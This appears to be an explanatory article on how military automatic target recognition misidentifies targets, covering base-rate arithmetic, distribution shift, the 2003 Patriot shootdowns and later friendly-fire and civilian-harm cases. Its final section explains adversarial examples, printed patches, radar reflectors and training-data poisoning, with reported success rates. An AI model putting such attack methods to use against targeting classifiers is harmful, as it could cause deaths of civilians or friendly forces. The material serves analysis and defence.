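# Target misidentification by military automatic target recognition systems

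## How does automatic target recognition work, and why does it make mistakes?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and classifies them as types of military target. The data may come from a video camera, a radar, a heat sensor or an underwater microphone. Armed forces use ATR in decision support systems, where the software proposes or ranks targets and a person decides whether to attack. They also use it in autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. ATR dates from the 1970s and is now used in missile defences, warships, surveillance aircraft and small attack drones.

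The most serious mistake ATR can make is misidentification, in which the software classifies a civilian, a civilian object or a friendly unit as an enemy target. Wrongful attacks can also happen because an operator misreads a correct display, or because a target database still lists a building that soldiers left years ago. Better recognition software would not prevent either of these errors. It is therefore important to distinguish these causes when examining any real case, including the shooting down of allied aircraft by US Patriot missile batteries in 2003. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, so critics should name the system they mean.

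### From sensor to decision

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, divides ATR into detection, classification and tracking in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). On a drone with a heat camera, the software scans each frame for patches that stand out from their surroundings, such as a warm shape in a cold field. It then estimates what the shape most likely is, such as a tank or a tractor, and follows it from frame to frame while predicting where it will go. Depending on how the designers connected the software, it may then draw a box on an operator's screen or steer a weapon. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones whose onboard computers take over for the final approach and search live video for military equipment.

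For decades, automatic target recognition software classified each detected object by comparing it with a library of target signatures stored by engineers. Signatures are the measurable features by which software can recognise a type of target. They are often shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) describe this method in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The software finds either a match or no match. If it finds several targets, it ranks them by rules that people wrote beforehand. It cannot learn a new signature once it is in use.

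Such software distinguishes civilian objects from military ones only by ignoring whatever doesn't match its library. It cannot check whether civilians are standing next to a tank. The only system in the survey known to recognize when a soldier had surrendered was Samsung's SGR-A1, a now-retired sentry robot that could detect raised arms.

Newer systems use learned classifiers, mostly neural networks. Developers feed the network many labelled images and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. For each new image, the network then produces a confidence score for each class, usually between 0 and 1, and the software acts if the score passes a threshold. Developers do not have to specify what a tank looks like, which saves labour and lets the network pick up distinctions that no engineer would have thought of. It also means that they do not know which features the network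 relies on unless they run experiments to find out.

### What a threshold does

Suppose a drone watches a road for a week and 1,000 vehicles pass. Twenty are missile launchers and 980 are civilian lorries. The classifier gives every vehicle a score for "launcher". With invented but plausible numbers, three settings of the threshold might work out like this:

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Lorries flagged | Share of alerts that are launchers |
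| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 89% |

A false positive is a non-target classified as a target, such as a lorry flagged as a launcher. A false negative is a target the system misses. Raising the score needed to flag an object reduces false positives but increases false negatives. No threshold eliminates both, because some lorries score higher than some launchers. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile has reason to set the threshold low, while a drone unit working over a town has reason to set it high.

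The example also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the system observes, which here is 2 percent. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of real targets that the software flags and *f* for the share of non-targets that it flags. Then

share of alerts that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

At the lowest threshold, *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.10, so the formula gives 16 percent. The formula gives 90 percent for the same software on a stretch of front where half of all vehicles are launchers. An accuracy figure alone can be just as misleading. A program that labelled every vehicle on the road a lorry would be right 98 percent of the time but would never find a launcher.

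### What SIPRI found in 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 154 military systems with some autonomous targeting function. In 50 of them, ATR served as a decision aid and a human operator decided whether to attack. Another 49, mainly defences against incoming projectiles, could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement. Crews generally supervised these systems and switched to autonomous mode only when a human would react too slowly. It was unclear from public sources whether a further 31, mostly air defence systems, could also fire on their own. The remaining 24, nearly all unarmed, gathered target information for others.

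Boulanin and Verbruggen described the recognition as "rudimentary". Most of the software could recognise only large, well-defined military objects such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used ATR to detect people, and they could establish that a target was human but not whether the person was a soldier. Citing a 2011 technical review, Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that ATR worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose significantly in worse weather or against cluttered backgrounds.

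Boulanin and Verbruggen blamed this on the algorithms and the data, since sensors had kept improving. Developers need examples of each target against many backgrounds and in many kinds of weather, but such data barely existed for many targets, especially people. Armed forces often classified the data that did exist, so engineers could not share it. Machine learning seemed to offer an easier route, but it was unpredictable, so its use in ATR had been confined to experimental research. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought the weaknesses were tolerable for many of the systems in the survey, because those systems only advised an operator and worked where civilians were unlikely to be.

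### What has changed since

The statement about machine learning went out of date almost immediately. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video with computer vision, sent its first algorithms to US special operations forces in Somalia by the end of 2017. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one live raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

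By 2026 learned classifiers were in routine use at the front in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. Neural networks detect equipment and personnel in a drone's video, a human operator makes the final decision on the target, and the drone can then follow it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The shortage of training data has also eased, at least for this war. Ukrainian companies can train their models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

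CSIS found in 2025 that fielded systems did only basic object recognition and tracking. Recognition range had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two in ideal conditions, but fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense city streets still caused problems. Boulanin and Verbruggen listed much the same conditions. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that CSIS describes, was trained on publicly available images and can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. The ability to recognise civilian cars could help the software avoid them or let an operator attack them, and the classifier does not determine how it is used.

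American attempts to run recognition on board the weapon have gone less well. In a March 2026 interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson), Manson says that ATR had not been successful on the autonomous drones she investigated. Developers adapted Maven algorithms to recognise Chinese destroyers from drones, and this sometimes worked. Russia may have gone further. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS judges it likely that the Russian V2U drone has selected its own targets in combat, partly because intercepted examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them.

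### How accurate are these systems?

Governments have published few figures, and the ones that exist measure different things. A week into Maven's combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the number from the news site Defense One. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the same early period. Both figures could be correct if the first was the share of real objects that the software named correctly, the second was the share of its alerts that were wrong, and the base rate was low, as on the invented road. But neither source gives a definition of its figure, and the 80 percent may simply have overstated the software's performance.

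The best current figure comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which reports that a detection system trained on Avengers Labs, the platform that holds the 5 million frames, finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in drone video, taking 2.2 seconds per item. UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network* specifies that the 70 percent counts unique pieces of equipment. When that article appeared, developers were still working on detection at night. Janes, the defence publisher, put the volume in August 2026 at more than 100,000 video streams a month.

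The 70 percent figure is a detection rate, the *d* in the formula above. The ministry does not give the false-alarm rate, *f*, which matters most to a civilian on a farm tractor. A detector that found 70 percent of tanks could also flag one tractor in a thousand, or one in three.

### When the data change

A recognition system's measured accuracy applies only to the data used to measure it. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant, and the task was to find a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead, and the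 task was to find several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 percent.

This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. It makes the threshold a weaker safeguard, because the network learned how to assign confidence scores from the old data. An operator who set the threshold at 0.85 to exclude doubtful cases would still have let these errors through. Simpson's figure is a spoken estimate, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the errors.

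Maven had the same problem in the field. Manson recounts that when US forces began using it to help Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column north of Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. By May, Kraus writes, US forces were frequently passing on locations found with Maven's help. Distribution shift can often be corrected, but this requires fresh, labelled data, and Maven's software did not work well for a period before the team had that data.

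### Learning the background instead of the target

MSTAR, a data set that the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s, contains radar images of ten military vehicles. They were made with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground day or night and in any weather. Neural networks now classify the MSTAR test images with about 99 percent accuracy. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) examines how much of that accuracy depends on the vehicle itself.

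Shaya trained and tested networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything except the vehicle blanked out. He did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer, larger set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of terrain. He also trained networks on the ATRNet-STAR images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

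| Accuracy (%) | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A neural network shown only a thin frame of ground from MSTAR radar images, with no vehicle in it, still named the right vehicle almost three times in four. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the collectors not placing vehicles on randomly chosen ground, which made the ground's texture and brightness correlate with vehicle type. Radar researchers have warned about this since 2004.

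The 73 percent shows that the background was enough to identify the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image used it. The last column is better evidence that networks use the background. On new terrain, they did eight points better when Shaya removed it, so it must have been misleading them. Even a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background, slightly more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs.

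Shaya also isolated the effect of viewing angle, which the Air Force test had mixed with other changes. He held the amount of training data fixed and varied the radar's downward angle. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Training on more angles did not help unless one of them was close to the test angle.

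Shaya's last experiment is the most relevant to misidentification. Because real libraries have gaps, he trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and images of ten others only at an angle 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those ten fell to 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. The networks labeled 89.5 percent of the images of those ten as one of the other 30. They identified the 30 reasonably well, so a user checking the system's performance at that angle would have noticed little wrong.

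These networks had no option to answer "unknown", and Shaya counted labels rather than confidence scores, so a fielded system with a strict confidence threshold might reject some of these images. The experiment also used only civilian vehicles. Still, an armed force is likely to hold many more radar images of enemy launchers than of each local make of fuel lorry, and the experiment suggests that its system would then mistake lorries for launchers more often than the reverse. As a simple precaution, Shaya proposes that the system compare its viewing angle, which is always available, with the angles in its library and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large.

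### Failures that nobody can list in advance

*Known Unknowns*, a report by Holland Michel (2021) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines failures that nobody anticipates. An autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. In war, the data will sometimes fall short because conditions are harsh, change quickly and involve deliberate deception, and because a battlefield will always vary more than any sample of it. Some failures are therefore certain, but testers cannot predict all of them because they can only test the conditions they have thought to include. Holland Michel calls these failures "known unknowns".

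In a video demonstration in October 2020, an executive of a firm that makes military sensors boasted that its targeting software could tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* recounts the episode and adds a hypothetical case in which an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators standing close together for a group of people. If that error had never come up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

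Neither one video nor the argument shows how often such errors happen. The argument would apply equally to a system that failed once a day and one that failed once in ten years, and a commander choosing between them needs to know the rate. Holland Michel also told UNIDIR (2021), in its announcement of the report, that autonomous systems are unique because their ways of failing are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", which is probably too strong. The general kind of distribution shift can often be foreseen, and Simpson introduced his own result with a sarcastic "What a surprise". A team that moves a system from desert to snow, or from a slanting view to an overhead one, can expect trouble and test for it.

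The remaining errors come from cases that no one has put in a test set, such as the tree in the car park. Holland Michel is concerned that such errors can carry through to later decisions. A reconnaissance drone might wrongly report that an area probably holds no civilians, and the soldiers who act on the report would have no sign that it was faulty and, in a fast-moving fight, no time to check.

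## Which misidentifications have been recorded in war, and what caused them?

Armed forces seldom publish what their recognition software displayed before a mistaken attack. The fullest public record concerns Patriot, a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. British and American investigators examined both cases and published summaries.

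### The Tornado

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the air force's inquiry, gives the time as 23:48 on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so sources differ on the date.

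The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

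Patriot's software used the older method of matching objects to stored signatures. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base, so the software, applying them as written, misidentified it as a missile. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

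One of the criteria was the lack of an IFF reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked the system before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have prevented the aircraft from replying in that code too.

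The Ministry of Defence also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that a computer decided to fire. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

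Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little about Iraq's weapons or how to spot a false alarm.

### The F/A-18

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the findings of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the war, on the shooting down of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq on 2 April. Two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery identified one as an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading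 for the battery and the unit it was defending. The command centre ordered two launches, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. But two Patriot batteries using similar software and watching the same jet could easily make the same error, so the second report added much less evidence than one from an independent sensor would have.

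CENTCOM's summary did not explain how anyone mistook the jet for a much faster missile, so the software's role is less certain than in the Tornado case. There is evidence, however, that Patriot computers were making this kind of error. An eyewitness named Riggs, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database, said operators' screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist or were really US aircraft. In one command post, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

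### Where the inquiries differ

CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and said that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it criticised the rules themselves. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He named the transponder, the wide criteria for classifying targets, and rules that did too little to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF (Caplin, 2004).

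The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. It found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that US air defence systems did not reliably share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation as poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

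These findings are compatible, but they lead to different repairs. A better transponder would have saved the Tornado, but it would not have protected the next aircraft whose transponder failed. McCarthy, an MIT student, reanalysed the case in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) and argued that accidents in complex systems often come from the way parts interact, and that air defences need another way to identify aircraft when the main one fails.

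The Defense Science Board counted a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery it mistook for an enemy one. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) identifies the aircraft as an F-16 and reports no casualties. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* says Patriot targeted a third coalition aircraft, possibly this F-16, besides the two it shot down. None of these accounts says whether the F-16's software or its pilot misidentified the battery.

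### Two errors in 41,000 flights

During the 30 days the Defense Science Board examined, Patriot batteries engaged 11 objects, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft therefore made up 18 percent of the engagements. The error rate looks much lower when measured against all coalition flights, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) in that period and the batteries shot down one aircraft per 20,500 sorties.

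A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how many alarms are false, which depends on the base rate. In the table, the software is assumed to have flagged all nine missiles, and only the rate at which it misclassified friendly aircraft varies.

| Friendly aircraft misclassified | False alarms | Missiles flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per 20,500 sorties | 2 | 9 | 18% |
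| 1 per 4,100 sorties | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 1 per 1,000 sorties | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 per 100 sorties | 410 | 9 | 98% |

If the software had misclassified one aircraft per 1,000 sorties, 41 of 50 alarms would have been false. For only one in ten alarms to be false, it could have misclassified only one aircraft in the whole war.

The first row matches the real shootdowns, but the real misclassification rate was probably higher, since Riggs's account suggests that crews sometimes held their fire. The public summary does not say how much higher, and the Board's full report is classified. Sorties are also a crude unit, because some aircraft never flew near a battery while others passed several. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to happen a few times.

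The same arithmetic applies to IFF. If transponders had failed on one sortie in 100, 410 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles would not have replied when queried. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a target is hostile unless transponders almost never fail, and the Board had found the opposite.

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, 41 false alarms would have made up only 4 percent of all alarms, and trusting the software would have been sensible. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks call for largely automatic operation. Patriot crews had trained for such attacks, but they faced far fewer missiles in this war.

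### Would more human control have helped?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, only partly describes the shootdowns. The term suggests a lapse by the operators, but those who shot down the Tornado did what the army had trained them to do. They had a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the display against.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This might have saved the Tornado, if the crew had used that control to wait. It seems less likely to have saved the F/A-18, because people at two batteries and a command centre had already considered that track and reinforced each other's mistake. Another person helps only if that person has different information or a reason to doubt the first report. The US Army later addressed the cause more directly than an extra approval step would, by giving Patriot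 battalions satellite radio links to the headquarters that authorises engagements and changing the software to classify objects better.

### The Red Sea, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One crew ejected before a missile hit their jet, and a second missile passed a plane length or two behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Yemen's Houthi forces had fired at the carrier group.

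The Navy's investigation describes much the same conditions as in 2003. IFF on the cruiser had failed repeatedly, and so had Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was down. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Air Force Times (2025). After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order.

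Neither account says that recognition software labelled the jet a missile. Software still contributed, because faults in Aegis, the ship's combat system, affected IFF. TWZ reports that the Navy found the IFF problem across its fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves this out and names only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, weak backup for the captain and poor cohesion across the group. Investigators held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. Calling this an ATR error would be misleading on the published evidence, but a crew with working IFF would probably not have fired.

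### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, which seemed to suggest a ground-based system such as Patriot. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, citing three people familiar with initial reports. TWZ could not confirm the Journal's story but thought the damage to one aircraft was consistent with an attack from the air.

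In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that US Congressional Research Service figures listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. This leaves the cause open. If the Journal is right, the case shows how a fighter pilot can mistake an ally for an enemy, but it is evidence about ATR only if the pilot relied on such software.

An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected safely. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That phrase could cover an error by a pilot, a sensor or a classifier. A full investigation is under way.

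### Barisha and Minab

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home. US helicopters hit their vehicle, killing two of them and blowing off the right arm of the third, Barakat. Project Maven's software had detected a vehicle that human observers missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, cites Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven for the software's role. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

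If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone still had to judge that the people inside were enemies, and there is no indication in the account that Maven made that judgment. Yet without the detection, the labourers might have driven past unnoticed. Accurate detection can therefore contribute to civilian deaths when the people who receive it have little time or information to identify what was detected.

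The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 may have had a different cause. One explanation is that the attackers used outdated target data. In that case, the weapon could have hit the building listed in the database.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Individual cases cannot show whether recognition software increases civilian harm overall. In November 2026 Airwars tried to examine the overall effect by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, which Airwars published with The Intercept. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

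| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes grew 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but that increase could easily be due to chance, because the comparison is between about nine strikes and a little over thirty.

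US policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions, according to The Intercept (2019). Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

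The timing of the rise in US drone strikes in Somalia suggests that policy contributed more than Maven did, at least at first. Inquirer News' *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) reports Amnesty International's finding that strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in the rest of that year and 47 in 2018, or just under four a month in both periods. The pace tripled to 12 a month in early 2019. Maven could have contributed to that rise, although its users in Somalia had found the software useless in its first months there and disconnected it.

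Airwars' "before" period also includes those eight months under the looser rules, so its comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The study does not count misidentifications. Maven could raise civilian deaths without any classification errors, because it could help commanders find more targets to strike, and a strike on a correctly identified fighter can still kill people nearby.

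Airwars and The Intercept acknowledge that other factors contributed, and conclude only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and would need a record of what the software had labelled before each strike.

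## Can an opponent make a military vision system misidentify a target?

The mistakes described so far were accidents, but an opponent can also cause such mistakes on purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Researchers have fooled recognition software with adversarial examples many times in simulation and several times outdoors. In most of the recent tests on aerial images, they tried to hide a vehicle from the software. Making a civilian vehicle look military is more dangerous to civilians, but there is much less evidence about it.

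### Why a small change can flip the answer

Someone who has a copy of a neural network can calculate, for every pixel in an image, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the network's confidence scores towards a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues published the standard one-step formula in 2014:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and *x′* is the altered image. The loss, *L*, measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The gradient, ∇*L*, measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, +1 or −1, and *ε* is the small amount by which every pixel changes. To get a particular wrong label, such as "tank", the attacker instead changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

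Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. For a picture of a bus the total is 1, which the usual conversion turns into 73 percent confidence in "bus". Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and *ε* is 0.02, a change that few people would notice. If every pixel changes by *ε* in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, and confidence drops to 27 percent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by only 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like this when the changes are small.

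Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe the best-known examples, which are old. Classifiers mistook slightly altered images of school buses for ostriches, and turtles for rifles. The turtle was 3D-printed, and Puscas notes in *AI and International Security*, a UNIDIR report, that it fooled the classifier from various angles and in different light.

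### Altering the image, the object or the training data

The formula assumes that the attacker can edit the image after the camera has taken it. In war, the attacker would have to break into the drone or its data link to do this. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, consider this unlikely because armed forces protect such systems well.

Changing the scene in front of the sensor is usually easier. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, designed by a similar calculation, that an opponent fixes to an object or places near it. The pattern has to work after printing, from a distance and in changing light, so it is often large and obvious to a person.

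Decoys are an older and simpler method. An inflatable tank reproduces the target signature of a real one, so its makers don't need to know anything about the network, and it may fool people too. A missile fired at a decoy is wasted, and it could kill civilians if the decoy is beside a house.

Data poisoning means corrupting the images or labels a network learns from. Puscas points out that an attacker could do this without touching the drone, by altering public data that software companies use. Ukraine's ZIR kit learned from public images, so it could be vulnerable, although there is no indication that anyone tampered with those images.

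### Hiding a target or creating one

An opponent causes a false negative by hiding a military object, and a false positive by making a civilian or friendly object look hostile. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of traffic light detectors, similarly distinguishes "vanishing" from "fabrication" attacks, and adds a third type that changes an object's label. An attack that makes the software label a bus as a military truck is of this third type, but it is also a false positive in targeting because the bus is civilian.

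Researchers have good reason to study how to hide vehicles from recognition systems, because an army controls its own vehicles and wants to protect them. Few opponents would want a civilian bus attacked, though some might want this to provoke outrage or use up the other side's missiles. To make a friendly unit look hostile to its own side, an opponent would have to get near that unit's vehicles or corrupt its data. Hiding vehicles can still endanger civilians indirectly, because a unit that keeps missing disguised tanks may lower its confidence threshold and accept more false positives.

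### Tests on aerial, radar and infrared images

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide three real cars from a detector whose inner workings they fully knew. They first pasted patches into digital images. A patch on the roof cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by 73 percent, and strips on the ground around the car cut it by 86 percent.

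They then printed the patches and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up beside a street. The roof patch now worked better, leaving confidence at 20 to 34 percent of its normal level, compared with 43 to 75 percent for the strips. From a drone at about 60 metres, confidence with the roof patch was 21 to 75 percent of normal. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips did worse because small placement errors matter more for a pattern beside the car than for one that moves with it.

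These figures measure how far confidence fell, not how many cars the system missed, which depends on the confidence threshold. Part of the drop may come from covering the roof with anything. In the digital images, a random patch on the roof cut confidence by 29 percent, but Woo and Lee give no outdoor figure for a random patch.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, addressed this problem by subtracting the effect of a control patch of the same size. Against four object detectors, their decals never gained more than 2.6 percentage points over the control in simulation. The decals did better against some programs that label each pixel of an image. A physical test with printed decals found no effect, but the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3 percent, so the test could not rule out the 12.1 percent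 that the simulation predicted.

Attacks on radar systems have had higher success rates, but only in computer simulations. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated four small metal reflectors at calculated positions on and around each vehicle in MSTAR, a set of military radar images. The attack assumed full access to the network but no knowledge of the radar's viewing angle. The network mislabelled 69.1 percent of the images it had previously classified correctly, compared with 7.4 percent when the reflectors were placed randomly, so their positions mattered much more than the extra bright spots they created. When the viewing angle was known, the success rate reached 99.2 percent.

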